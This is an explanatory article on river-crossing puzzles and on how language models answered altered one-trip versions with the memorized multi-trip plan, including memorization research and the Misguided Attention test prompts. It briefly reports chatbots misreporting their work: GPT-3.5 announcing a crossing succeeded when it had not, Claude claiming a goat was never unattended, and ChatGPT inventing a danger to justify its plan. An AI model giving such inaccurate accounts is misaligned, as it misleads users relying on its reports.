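# One-trip river-crossing puzzles that language models answer with the classic multi-trip plan

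## The original puzzles and the changes that leave only one crossing

A river-crossing puzzle is a logic puzzle in which a group of people, animals or goods must get from one bank of a river to the other in a boat too small to take them all at once. It usually has two rules. The capacity rule limits what the boat can carry at once, and the safety rule says who or what may not stay together on a bank. The two best-known examples are the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which takes seven crossings, and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which takes eleven. (A crossing is one passage of the boat over the river, in either direction.)

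Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reproduce both solutions easily. Since 2024 people have also been giving them altered versions that need only one crossing, for example because the boat has room for everyone or because only one passenger wants to cross. Many models have replied with the long plan anyway. Judging these replies takes some care, because some changes that seem to make the puzzle trivial still require five or nine crossings.

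### Two old puzzles

The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle is number 18 in *Propositiones ad acuendos iuvenes* ("Problems to sharpen the young"), a Latin collection from around the year 800. Most historians credit the collection to Alcuin of York, who ran Charlemagne's palace school, but the evidence is thin. According to MacTutor's *Propositiones ad acuendos iuvenes by Alcuin*, a page from the University of St Andrews, the only direct proof that Alcuin produced such puzzles is a letter to Charlemagne that mentions some arithmetical amusements enclosed with it. Burkholder, in *Alcuin of York's Propositiones ad Acuendos Juvenes*, finds this tenuous because Alcuin could have sent problems that he did not write. According to MacTutor, there are no known river-crossing puzzles earlier than those in the collection.

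A farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer is on the other bank, the wolf will eat the goat, and the goat will eat the cabbage. The puzzle can be solved only because the wolf won't eat the cabbage.

One can solve this by trial and error, but it helps to write down who is on which bank. Each such arrangement is called a state. The farmer, the wolf, the goat and the cabbage can each be on either bank, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The boat needs no separate entry because it is always where the farmer is. A state is unsafe if the goat is with the wolf, the cabbage or both while the farmer is on the other bank. There are three unsafe states with the farmer on the near bank and three with the farmer on the far bank, which leaves ten safe states.

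A solution is then a path through safe states, from everyone on the near bank to everyone on the far bank. Stanford CS221's *Search*, a set of lecture notes from a course on artificial intelligence, introduces the whole subject of search with this puzzle. The notes draw a tree of every possible sequence of crossings that never returns to an earlier state, and exactly two branches of the tree reach the goal. Both take seven crossings. One of them, which is also Alcuin's own answer, goes like this:

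1. The farmer takes the goat over.
2. The farmer comes back alone.
3. The farmer takes the wolf over.
4. The farmer brings the goat back.
5. The farmer takes the cabbage over.
6. The farmer comes back alone.
7. The farmer takes the goat over.

The other solution swaps the wolf and the cabbage. The surprising step is the fourth, in which the farmer brings the goat back. This step is also why no shorter plan works. The goat has to go first. After taking either of the other items across, the farmer must return for the last one and cannot leave the goat with the item that has just arrived. So the goat has to go back and cross again later. The plan therefore needs four forward crossings, two for the goat and one each for the wolf and the cabbage, with three return crossings between them.

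The second puzzle descends from number 17 in the same collection. Three men, each with a sister, must cross in a boat for two, and no woman may be with another man unless her brother is there. Later writers turned the brothers and sisters into jealous husbands and their wives, and near the end of the nineteenth century the couples became missionaries and cannibals. In that version, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that carries at most two people and cannot cross empty. If any missionaries are on a bank, the cannibals there may not outnumber them.

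The husbands and wives puzzle and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle each take at least eleven one-way crossings. Pressman and Singmaster (1989) give that figure for the husbands and wives in *The jealous husbands and The missionaries and cannibals*. For the missionaries, Spahn and Zeilberger (2022) used a computer to list every shortest solution in *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem*, and found four. MacTutor invites its readers to get the brothers and sisters across in nine, but that works only if a woman sitting in the boat at the water's edge does not count as being with the people on the bank. On the usual reading of the rule, that puzzle also takes eleven.

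From here on, "the classic plan" means the well-known solution to the unaltered puzzle: seven crossings for the farmer, eleven for the missionaries.

### What each change does to the answer

The simplest change is a bigger boat. In *The Alcuin number of a graph*, Csorba, Hurkens and Woeginger (2012) generalized the farmer's puzzle to any number of items and any list of pairs that cannot stay together unwatched. They note that one trip is enough if the boat has room for all the items, whatever the conflicts. The safety rule matters only when the farmer is somewhere else, and when everything fits in the boat, the farmer can stay with the items the whole time. A one-trip variant is an altered puzzle like this, whose shortest correct answer is a single crossing.

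Csorba and colleagues work out how many crossings the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle takes with boats of different sizes. The farmer needs seven crossings if the boat has room for one item, three if it has room for two, and one if it has room for three. With room for two, the farmer can take the goat over, come back, and then take the wolf and the cabbage together.

Csorba and colleagues count only the items toward the boat's capacity, while in MacTutor's version the boat carries two at a time, including the man. So "the boat holds three" could mean three items, which takes one crossing, or the farmer and two items, which takes three. A fair test has to make clear which. Some puzzles give the capacity as a weight, such as one about four people and a boat that carries 300 kilograms, so the solver has to add up weights instead of counting seats.

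A second kind of change keeps the same boat but changes the goal so that only one item has to cross. If that item is the goat, the farmer needs one crossing, because the wolf and the cabbage can safely wait together on the near bank. This crossing is also the first step of the classic plan. If only the wolf has to cross, the farmer can't take it first, because the goat would eat the cabbage. The farmer has to take the goat over, come back, and then take the wolf, which makes three crossings. Getting only the cabbage across also takes three. Removing items from the puzzle can work too, since a farmer with only a goat needs one crossing.

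Now take away the safety rule and change nothing else. The wolf is a vegetarian, perhaps, and the goat has already eaten. It is tempting to say that the farmer now needs only one crossing, and that is wrong, because the boat is still small. Say there are *n* items and the boat has room for *c* of them besides the farmer. Each forward crossing moves at most *c* items, so the farmer needs at least *n*/*c* forward crossings, rounded up to a whole number. Between each forward crossing and the next comes one return. The total is therefore

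2 × ceil(*n*/*c*) − 1

where "ceil" means "round up". With three items and room for one, that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The farmer takes the wolf, comes back, takes the goat, comes back, and takes the cabbage. Compared with the classic plan this saves two crossings, namely the one that brought the goat back and the one that took it over again.

The missionaries and cannibals need a different formula, since they have no ferryman and row themselves. Someone has to bring the boat back each time, and that person then has to cross again. Suppose *N* people have a boat for *c*, and they make *k* forward crossings with *k* − 1 returns in between. The forward crossings carry at most *k* × *c* people, and each return takes at least one person back. At the end, then, at most *k* × *c* − (*k* − 1) people are across, which is the same as *k* × (*c* − 1) + 1. For this to reach *N*, *k* has to be at least (*N*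 − 1)/(*c* − 1). The total number of crossings is

2 × ceil((*N* − 1)/(*c* − 1)) − 1

for two or more people and a boat with at least two seats. Six people in a boat for two therefore need 2 × 5 − 1 = 9 crossings, even if they are all the best of friends. NZMaths, a New Zealand site for teachers, has pupils find this pattern with counters or by walking across the classroom. Its answers agree with the formula: nine trips for six people and seventeen for ten. With a boat for three, four or five people need three trips, and six or seven people need five.

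So if the cannibals lose their appetite, the missionaries' puzzle still takes nine crossings. If they keep it but the boat has three seats, the answer is five. Spahn and Zeilberger give a recipe that works here: two cannibals go over and one comes back, all three missionaries go over, one cannibal comes back, and the three cannibals cross together. Nothing shorter is possible, since six people in a boat for three need five crossings even with no safety rule at all. With four seats or five the answer is three, because somebody still has to row back for the rest. Only the sixth seat turns the puzzle into a one-trip variant. (John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, was inventing altered missionaries puzzles decades before there were chatbots to try them on.)

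| Change to the puzzle | Wolf, goat and cabbage | Missionaries and cannibals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 |
| No safety rule, same boat | 5 | 9 |
| One more place in the boat | 3 | 5 |
| Room for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Only the goat has to cross | 1 | does not apply |
| Only the wolf, or only the cabbage, has to cross | 3 | does not apply |

In both puzzles, the safety rule adds only two crossings, and the small boat makes the rest necessary. This matters when someone tests a model with a harmless wolf. If the boat still holds only one item at a time, the correct answer is five crossings, so replies of "seven" and "one" are both wrong, and a tester who expects "one" is also mistaken.

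### Scoring an answer

The question "What is the minimum number of crossings?" has one right answer, so replies to it can be marked more strictly than replies to "How does the farmer get everything across?", which has any number of right answers. In NRICH's *River Crossing*, a page for schools about a fox, a hen and a sack of corn, pupils are first asked for a way across, and then for more than one way that uses the minimum number of crossings.

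The difference is easy to miss with the original puzzle because the well-known plan is also a shortest plan, but longer plans exist. *Extra pearls in graph theory* (Petrunin, 2018) likewise counts exactly two solutions, provided the farmer never repeats a position. Without that condition, the number of solutions is unlimited. For example, the farmer could take the goat over, bring it straight back, and then carry out the classic plan, making nine crossings. The first two are unnecessary, but the plan is still valid because nothing gets eaten and everything arrives.

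The classic seven-crossing plan still works with a bigger boat, because loosening the capacity rule leaves every step legal. Making the wolf harmless loosens the safety rule in the same way. If a model is asked how the farmer gets across with a boat that holds all three items, and it gives the classic plan, its answer breaks no rule of the puzzle. One can fairly object that nobody would cross that way and that such a question normally asks for a sensible plan, but showing that a plan is wasteful is weaker than showing that an answer is false. A tester who wants a clean result should ask for the minimum number of crossings, which makes the seven-crossing answer wrong.

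Replies to a one-trip variant can fail in several distinct ways. When the boat has room for all three items, answering "seven" to a question about the minimum number of crossings gives a wrong number. Answering "how?" with the classic plan gives a needless plan, which is valid but far longer than necessary.

An impossible plan is worse, since it would fail if someone tried it. It might put two items in a boat with room for one, leave the goat alone with the cabbage, or start a crossing from the bank where the boat isn't. If the puzzle has fewer items, a plan can also be impossible because it includes one that isn't there, such as a wolf when the puzzle has only a farmer and a goat.

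A reply can contain the correct answer and still add unnecessary steps. Suppose only the goat has to cross and the model gives the classic plan. The first crossing completes the task, but the fourth takes the goat back and the seventh brings it over again. The goat does end up on the right bank, and the first step alone would be a correct answer, but the whole reply is little evidence that the model understood the question. A similar problem arises when a reply mentions that everyone fits in the boat and then lists seven steps anyway. There is no obviously right way to mark such replies, but the tester should choose a rule before looking at them.

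A reply can also be only partly right, for instance when it gives the correct number of crossings after an impossible plan. Graders can handle this by giving separate credit for each part. *GIM* (2026), a collection of test problems for language models, does this for a wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle with weight limits and an extra passenger, a dove that provides lift. The minimum is three crossings, and the marking scheme has separate criteria for ruling out one crossing, ruling out two, showing a plan of three, and concluding that three is the minimum.

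Two crossings can't be the answer because they would leave the farmer on the wrong side of the river. In all the puzzles above, everyone starts on the near bank and the last crossing goes forward, so the number of crossings must be odd, and any even answer, such as six, is wrong.

Some people use "trip" to mean there and back, and on that count the classic plan has four trips, the last of them one-way. This could cause confusion when marking answers to the original puzzle, or to a variant that takes three or five crossings, but not to a one-trip variant, because the answer is one on either count.

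### How a model can learn the plan by heart

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities are useless until developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model writes a reply one token at a time. Developers train it further to make it a useful assistant, but most of what it can recite comes from the first stage of training.

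A model can learn the solution to the wolf puzzle from its training text, without anyone entering it by hand. If thousands of web pages follow the puzzle with the same seven steps, training on each one adjusts the model's parameters in roughly the same direction. *GIM* describes the puzzle as among the most heavily represented reasoning problems in training data, which is plausible because it has been used in classrooms since Charlemagne's time.

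Good evidence shows that repetition of this kind leads to memorization. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models learn facts, calls this the most widely corroborated result in the field, and adds that larger models memorize more, and after fewer repetitions. Most of the evidence comes from models that had already finished training, where it is hard to tell whether a model recalls a sentence because it was common or because it was simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training their own models. They inserted selected passages into the training text, randomly assigning each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or as many as 256 times, and trained matching models without the insertions. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the training text, and the models could forget a passage that stopped appearing partway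 through training.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied why models forget memorized text, using Pythia, a family of small models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For memorized passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, the rest of the data kept pushing the parameters away from the memorized wording, so the model needed repeated copies to retain it. This effect was much weaker for rarer memorized passages. A puzzle that appears repeatedly throughout training provides the repetition a model needs to keep it memorized.

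These experiments measure word-for-word recall in models far smaller than the ones people use today. A model that gives the classic plan is usually recalling something less exact. The plan circulates in many wordings, with a fox and a hen as often as a wolf and a goat, so the model has probably learned the pattern of the solution more than any particular text. Applying the experiments' results to this looser kind of memory takes a modest inference. An altered puzzle is close to a worst case for such a memory, because it may differ from the original in only a single number or clause, and nearly all of its wording then matches the puzzle that the familiar seven steps solve.

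## Two chickens, one goat and a harmless wolf: the first demonstrations

On 22 June 2024 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France, posted on X about ChatGPT's answer to a river-crossing puzzle. A farmer wants to cross a river with two chickens, in a boat that "only has room for one person and two animals". The task was to find "the minimum number of crossings the farmer needs to get to the other side" with the chickens. The correct answer is one, but ChatGPT answered five.

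Gowers said everyone knew ChatGPT was bad at such problems, and proposed measuring how bad by a "crapness ratio", the model's answer divided by the correct one. Five crossings instead of one gives a ratio of 5, and Gowers asked whether anyone could beat it. FavTutor, a tutoring site, collected some of the replies. One user reported that Claude 3.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had answered three crossings. FavTutor's writers got the same result as Gowers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, while the full-sized GPT-4o answered correctly.

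None of these wrong answers is seven, the number of crossings in the classic plan, which a model reciting that plan word for word would have given. Three would be right if the boat had room for only one chicken at a time, so Claude may have counted the farmer as one of the two animals, which is roughly FavTutor's explanation. Five is harder to explain, because it would be right for three harmless passengers carried one at a time, and there are only two chickens. These models seem to have kept the old puzzle's repeated crossings without its details.

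Small changes to the prompt were enough to fix the answer. One user replaced the chickens with "animals", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the puzzle at the first attempt. The change may have helped because the model no longer had to connect "chickens" with the "two animals" in the boat, or because the question now looked less like the farmyard puzzle in the training text. The same user found that generic names also helped with the wolf, goat and cabbage, which is weak evidence for the second explanation. Another user pasted the chicken question five times into a single prompt and got the right answer in 15 attempts out of 15. A model that failed one time in five would get 15 right in a row only about once in 28 tries. But the post does not report results for the question pasted only once, so it is hard to say how much the repetition helped.

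The worst answer came when the prompt said that the farmer did not need to cross at all. According to The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*, GPT-4o still produced a plan with nine crossings, which also left chickens alone with wolves. Gowers's ratio is undefined in this case because the correct number of crossings is zero.

### A man, a goat and a boat

An even smaller puzzle was circulating a month earlier. Abhijit Mahabal, an engineer at Pinterest, sent it to Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, who forwarded it to others. The economist Gary Smith wrote about it in *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (Mind Matters, 2024). The user asks ChatGPT to solve a puzzle, explains that "A man and a goat are on one side of the river" and that they have a boat, and asks, "How can they both go across?"

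ChatGPT replied that the man takes the goat over, leaving the boat behind, then returns alone with the boat and finally takes the cabbage across. The first step would require the man and the goat to cross without the boat. The question doesn't mention a cabbage, so it can only have come from the old puzzle.

Hofstadter did not know which version of ChatGPT had produced this, so Smith put the question to three other chatbots. All of them failed, each in its own way:

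- GPT-3.5 had the man take the goat over, return alone, fetch the goat back, cross alone and then come back to join the goat. This is six crossings, and it leaves both of them on the bank where they started. The reply nevertheless announced that both had crossed successfully.
- Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, had the man row over, leave the boat there and walk back across the river. He then took the goat over in the boat that he had just left on the far side.
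- Google's Gemini had the man take the goat over twice without ever bringing it back. It explained that the goat was never alone, although its own second step left the goat alone on the far bank.

These plans are impossible or fail, and they wouldn't solve the original puzzle either. In the replies from GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the first step already puts the man and the goat on the far bank, so the remaining steps are unnecessary.

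At least one model did produce a workable long plan. Tansy Hoskins tried nearly the same question on ChatGPT 3.5 and got five crossings: the man goes over alone, comes back, takes the goat over, comes back again for no reason and crosses once more. Every step is allowed, and both end up on the far side. When Hoskins asked why they didn't go together, ChatGPT answered that the goat might eat the man's belongings, or even the boat. The original question mentions no such danger. Because the explanation came only after the plan, it is little evidence of how the model arrived at five crossings, but it does show that the model could make up a new safety rule to defend its answer.

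Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, had been testing a version with only a sheep. On 20 June, two days before Gowers's post, he wrote that Claude still couldn't solve "the impossible one farmer one sheep one boat problem". He was joking when he called it "impossible", because his version removes the wolf, the cabbage and both rules, leaving nothing to work out. DailyAI (2024) reported that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that Fraser had not shown how Meta's own model did. DailyAI put the question to Meta AI, which also got it completely wrong and called it a "classic puzzle".

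DailyAI suspected that the word "trips" might prompt the old answer, since it appears in many versions of the old puzzle. It cited a user who left the word out and got a correct reply. But that user had also asked for the fastest way across and for step-by-step reasoning, and either request could explain the correct reply. Four chatbots failed Mahabal's goat question, which doesn't contain "trips" or "crossings". So "trips" isn't necessary for the mistake, though it may still make it more likely.

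### "Can you help me with a puzzle?"

A better-known clue about wording comes from a discussion of the goat question on the forum Lemmy, around May 2024. A user called kromem posted a reply from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. It correctly said that the man rows himself and the goat across, and that nothing more is needed because the question mentions no further constraints. A second user, asap, got the same answer, then asked again with "Can you help me with a puzzle?" at the start.

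Claude set out to get the man and the goat across "without leaving the goat unattended with something it might eat". In its plan, the man took the goat across, came back alone, got out of the boat, got back in, and crossed again. The plan used three crossings when one was enough. It ended with the claim that the goat was never unattended, although the goat was alone on the far bank during the second and third crossings.

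The opening line could plausibly matter because, in a model's training data, text that introduces a river crossing as a puzzle usually goes on to give a puzzle's solution. The second reply fits this explanation well, since it includes a safety rule from the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle that nobody had mentioned.

But chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Suppose the opening line made no difference, and Claude went wrong with probability *q* either way. The chance of two right answers without the line, followed by one wrong answer with it, would be

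(1 − *q*)² × *q*

This is at most 4/27, or about 15 percent, when *q* is one third. So chance alone could produce such a result fairly often, especially with many people trying variations and posting the ones that surprised them. Ten attempts with the line and ten without would be a much better test. If all ten without it were right and all ten with it were wrong, the probability of getting that result by chance would be below one in a million.

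The exchange therefore gives some evidence that calling something a puzzle can change Claude 3 Opus's answer. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that the word "puzzle" is needed to produce a wrong answer. Another user in kromem's thread asked GPT-4o, without calling it a puzzle, to explain in at most three sentences how a man with a boat and a goat can cross a river. In the reply, the man took the goat over, returned alone and only then picked up the boat.

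### A toothless wolf and a 100-foot boat

The goat and sheep questions remove most of the old puzzle at once. *The ‘Artificial Stubbornness’ of ChatGPT when Solving a Simple Puzzle*, an essay in International Policy Digest, is more methodical. It divides the puzzle into nine elements: the farmer and the three items, the goal of getting everything across, the boat, the limit of one item at a time, and the two pairs that cannot stay together. Its experiments then remove or change some of these, sometimes more than one at a time, since a new boat also meant dropping the capacity rule and the harmless cargo meant dropping the safety rule.

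| Question put to ChatGPT | Fewest crossings needed | What ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer must transport a goat and a cabbage; no river, boat or rules | None | A river crossing that also involves a wolf |
| Toothless wolf, dead goat, plastic cabbage; no safety rule | 5, with the one-item limit kept | Cabbage over first, farmer back alone, and so on |
| Boat 100 feet long and 10 feet wide; no capacity rule | 1 | Goat over first, farmer back alone, wolf over next, and so on |
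| A minister must get a farmer, a civil servant and donuts from New York to Amsterdam, with roller skates that allow one passenger, or Air Force One | 1 flight | One passenger at a time, with several returns to New York |
| A hungry farmer with the usual three items and a lunch finds a picnic table by a river | None | Everything must cross, one item at a time |

The 100-foot boat puzzle is the clearest case. The boat can carry everything in one trip, but the reply begins exactly like one of the two seven-crossing solutions. If the rest of the plan was also correct, it would have worked but included unnecessary crossings.

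The toothless wolf example is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. ChatGPT called the question a "classic river crossing puzzle" and wrongly warned against leaving certain items together, even though the goat was dead and the cabbage was plastic. But its first move was to take the cabbage, which in the original puzzle would leave the wolf free to eat the goat. Here, taking the cabbage and coming back alone are the first two steps of a correct five-crossing plan. The essay's quotation stops there, so readers can't tell whether the whole plan was right.

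ChatGPT's answer to the Amsterdam puzzle also departed from the classic plan. The civil servant corresponds to the goat, since the civil servant can't be left with either the farmer or the donuts. In the classic plan, the minister would bring the civil servant back after taking the farmer over. ChatGPT instead had the minister bring the farmer back, leave the civil servant with the donuts, and finally take the civil servant to Amsterdam a second time, although the civil servant had never returned. The example is still useful because almost none of the original wording remains. The puzzle has a minister on roller skates instead of a farmer in a rowing boat, and shares little else with the original besides the arrangement of forbidden pairs and the limit of one passenger. That was apparently enough for ChatGPT to produce the back-and-forth trips again, even with an aircraft available.

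The essay concludes that ChatGPT always gives the same standard answer, but its own examples suggest that the answers vary. Nearly all of them move things across one at a time, but in different orders and often with steps that make no sense. The essay doesn't name the version of ChatGPT or say how many times each question was asked, so an unusually bad reply could look typical.

### A picnic with no crossing

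By 2025 the steps had become correct, and the only error was that the model answered the wrong question. Global Nerdy's *Goats, cabbages, and wolves*, a blog post about ChatGPT 5, describes a picnic by a river with a goat and a cabbage. A wolf has just arrived, and the user asks what to do. There is no boat, and nobody wants to cross the river.

ChatGPT called this a variation of the classic puzzle and gave the full classic plan, which took the goat, the cabbage and the wolf safely across, although the user might have wanted to leave the wolf behind. In a new chat, the author replaced the cabbage with a chicken Caesar salad and again got seven correct crossings. For a third attempt, the author used a veggie burrito, turned on the "Thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before replying, and asked ChatGPT to think hard. After 17 seconds, ChatGPT answered that "Classic river-crossing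 rules apply" and sent the burrito over on the fifth crossing.

This is a clearer example of a remembered solution than most of the 2024 cases. GPT-3.5 had lost track of where the man was, but ChatGPT 5 tracked everyone's position correctly while solving a puzzle the user hadn't asked. Replacing the cabbage with a burrito didn't prevent the error, so the model wasn't relying on the exact list of items. It evidently spent the extra 17 seconds planning a river crossing instead of checking whether the puzzle called for one.

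When the author pointed out that the question had never mentioned crossing, ChatGPT agreed that it had jumped to the old puzzle and gave sensible advice, such as keeping the goat close and standing between it and the wolf. So the model could deal with the actual situation once the user had ruled out the puzzle. Its admission is weaker evidence about the cause of the mistake, since chatbots are quick to agree with users who correct them.

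The picnic question arguably invited an answer about the river-crossing puzzle. A goat, a cabbage and a wolf beside a river are an obvious allusion to it, and a person who knew the puzzle might have answered with a joke about boats. That would excuse mentioning the puzzle, but it is a weaker excuse for giving a full set of ferry instructions and saying nothing about the wolf standing there.

### Does a puzzle have to be hard?

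One person in kromem's thread made the same complaint about the goat, objecting that asking a chatbot to "solve this puzzle" implies that there is a puzzle to solve. Another compared the mistake to people falling for trick questions, arguing that a model trained on thousands of examples of the old puzzle has little basis for predicting that such a similar one has a trivial answer.

There is something in this. People often misremember puzzles, and someone who asks how a man and a goat can cross a river may well have forgotten the wolf and the cabbage. A helpful reader fills in what is missing. It would also explain why "Can you help me with a puzzle?" might make Claude's answer worse. (Some later models go further and treat a changed condition as a typing error.)

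GPT-4o gave a good example of such help in the same thread. Asked how a man and a goat could get across with a boat, it replied that the answer depended on the constraints, listed the ones it would assume, and gave the seven steps for the full puzzle. Then it added that if there were only the man and the goat, they could cross together. Some users found this reply perfectly reasonable. It is long-winded, but readers can see which question each answer belongs to.

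Most of the failures are different. None of the replies Smith collected stated a missing rule, and their plans wouldn't have solved a harder puzzle either. In a separate exchange, ignotum (2024) gave a chatbot the goat question as a riddle. The chatbot noted that the solution might depend on other characters, such as a wolf or cabbage, then said it would assume only the man and the goat were involved. It still had the man take the goat over, leave it there and return alone.

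Gowers's question is the best answer to the objection because it leaves little to guess. Gowers states how many animals the boat can hold and asks for the minimum number of crossings. ChatGPT answered five, but no sensible guess about what he meant leads to that number. It should have answered seven if it assumed he meant the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, or three if it assumed the boat could take only one chicken. Claude's answer of three is easier to defend as a guess, but it contradicts the stated capacity.

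The objection is strongest when the question asks only how to cross, as the goat question does, because a reader may reasonably wonder what the person asking had in mind. It does not apply when the question states the boat's capacity and asks for the minimum number of crossings.

### Screenshots as evidence

Critics of language models quickly drew broad conclusions from these examples. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such models have no common sense, no understanding of the world and no ability to plan, The Decoder reported. Smith argued in Mind Matters that the chatbots don't know what words mean, and that training on ever larger databases would not solve this. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly said that models make river-crossing mistakes because they have no real representation of what a man, a woman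 or a boat is.

The examples fit these claims, but they also fit the narrower claim that the model could solve the puzzle and the familiar wording interfered. The narrower claim is more natural because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the chicken question correctly when "chickens" was replaced with "animals", which should not have helped if the model had no usable idea of a boat. LeCun or Marcus could reply that an ability that depends on the word "chicken" is hardly understanding. That is a fair point about reliability, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

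How unreliable the models were is harder to say, because people tend to post failures rather than correct answers. Gowers's challenge asked for the highest ratio, which rewarded the worst answers. Some people did get correct replies. One person in kromem's thread got a single sentence from Gemini saying that the man rows the goat across, while Smith's Gemini had needed four trips. Another called the original ChatGPT screenshot a fake because the same prompt had worked for them. But a model that answers partly at random can easily get the same prompt right once and wrong another time, and faking is an unlikely explanation when so many people got similar failures from different chatbots.

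Few people recorded the exact settings they used. A chatbot's reply can depend on the version of the model, how much randomness the company allows, hidden instructions placed before the user's text, and anything said earlier in the conversation. Companies also update their models without changing the product's name, so a chatbot that answered a question wrongly in May might answer it correctly in June. A single genuine screenshot proves that a model can make the mistake, but estimating how often it does requires asking the same version the same question many times, in the same words, and counting all the answers.

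Early failures on the chicken puzzle did not limit what later models could do in mathematics. In May 2026, Gowers wrote about a combinatorics result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours. According to Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026), he judged it worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter" of a PhD.

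## A man, a sheep and a boat: a scored collection of altered puzzles

On 20 May 2024, while the goat question was circulating, cpldcpu, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, started a collection of similar puzzles called *Misguided Attention*. It takes well-known riddles, thought experiments and paradoxes and changes a detail or two so that the famous answer no longer fits. In one prompt, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead. Another puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box and asks how likely it is to be alive.

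At first the collection was a list of prompts, many with a short note on how models had replied. In November 2024 it also became a scored test.

### Three river prompts

Three of the early prompts are one-trip variants, and each is simpler than the one before.

| Prompt | What it removes from the old puzzle | cpldcpu's remark on the replies |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage and can take one at a time. How can he get the goat across uneaten? | The need to move the wolf and the cabbage | Every model tested gave a complex solution to the original puzzle |
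| A man and a sheep have a boat "with space for one human and one animal". How do they get across? | The wolf, the cabbage and the safety rule | Most models, if not all, gave overly complex scenarios |
| A man and his sheep have a boat that "can carry both him and the animal". How do both get across? | Also the need to work out whether they both fit | Some models got it, and most still gave messy solutions |

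The first prompt keeps almost all of the classic puzzle, including both forbidden pairs, and changes only the question at the end. The correct answer is the first step of the classic plan, so an answer that recites the whole plan is easy to spot but isn't strictly wrong.

The second prompt requires no planning. The solver only has to match "one human and one animal" to the man and the sheep, although Claude may have made a mistake at this same step with Gowers's chickens. The third prompt, which cpldcpu wrote to leave fewer opportunities to misunderstand the objective, removes even that step and nearly gives the answer away.

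Most models still sent the boat back and forth. Many also included precautions against something getting eaten. In some replies the man had to be kept from eating the sheep, and in others the sheep had to be kept from eating the grass. The prompt mentions no such danger, but every step in the old puzzle is explained by something getting eaten, and these models seem to have applied that idea to whatever was available. The invented dangers are better evidence of a remembered puzzle than the extra crossings are, because a careless solver might add a crossing for no reason but is unlikely to come up with a rule against eating the sheep.

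The remarks go from "all" to "most if not all" to "some get it", which suggests that stating the capacity outright helped a little. They are a weak basis for comparison because they include no dates, counts or model names. cpldcpu also noted that models were getting steadily better at these problems, so the third prompt may look easier partly because newer models tried it.

### Prompts without a boat

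In January 2025, version 0.3 added more than twenty prompts, four of which borrow from the river puzzle. Three of the four require no crossing. In the first, a farmer at a river has a cabbage and wants to feed a goat that loves cabbage. In the second, the farmer wants to get the cabbage to a vegetarian wolf. In the third, the cabbage is an undercover detective investigating vegetable theft, and the wolf and the goat run a food import business. Claude Sonnet suggested the last two. According to cpldcpu, many models still included a river crossing in their answers, much as ChatGPT 5 later did in the picnic example.

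The fourth is different because the classic plan is correct. Doom Slayer, the hero of a video game, has to move a bunny, a monster called a cacodemon and a scientist from one moon to another, teleporting with one at a time. The bunny would eat the cacodemon, and the cacodemon would eat the scientist. The cacodemon is therefore in the goat's position, and the answer takes seven teleports. A model that had learned to reply "just go across together" to every odd-looking river puzzle would get this one wrong, so it is a useful check on the others.

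Another of the additions is a close relative of the one-trip variants, and in one respect a better test. Four people have to cross a bridge at night with a single torch. They take 1, 3, 5 and 10 minutes, a group moves at the pace of its slowest member, and everyone must be over within 17 minutes. In the usual puzzle the bridge holds two people, so someone has to keep bringing the torch back. Here it holds four, and they can all walk over together in 10 minutes. If they go two at a time anyway, the best they can manage is 20 minutes:

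3 + 1 + 10 + 3 + 3 = 20

The time limit therefore makes the familiar plan wrong, not just wasteful. The three river prompts have no such constraint, since the question in each is only "how".

### From remarks to scores

cpldcpu set up the evaluation to keep track of the models' progress, which had become especially noticeable with OpenAI's o1. This was an early reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and the chain gave it a chance to correct its earlier mistakes. The evaluation was in place by cpldcpu's version 0.2, in November 2024. It scores only a subset of the prompts.

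Marking replies to such prompts takes judgment. The trolley prompt has no official answer, though a good reply should at least mention that the five people are dead. Graders could also reasonably disagree about whether to accept the classic plan as an answer to the first river prompt.

Dash (2025) reported in *Deepseek v3 0324*, a post on the blog of the software company Composio, that a new version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had doubled its predecessor's score on the evaluation in March 2025. That put it ahead of every other model without a reasoning mode.

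Some time after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, another programmer rewrote the test code and ran newer models through it. Google's Gemini models scored highest, and the fast, cheap Gemini 3 Flash was by far the best value. Claude Opus also did well. With its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 50.1 percent, close to the best result for any model without reasoning and behind only Anthropic's. The programmer compared this with 30.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered "three" to the chicken question. GPT-5.2 Pro did very well but was slow and cost about three times as much to run as Gemini. OpenAI's other GPT models scored lower than DeepSeek V3.2.

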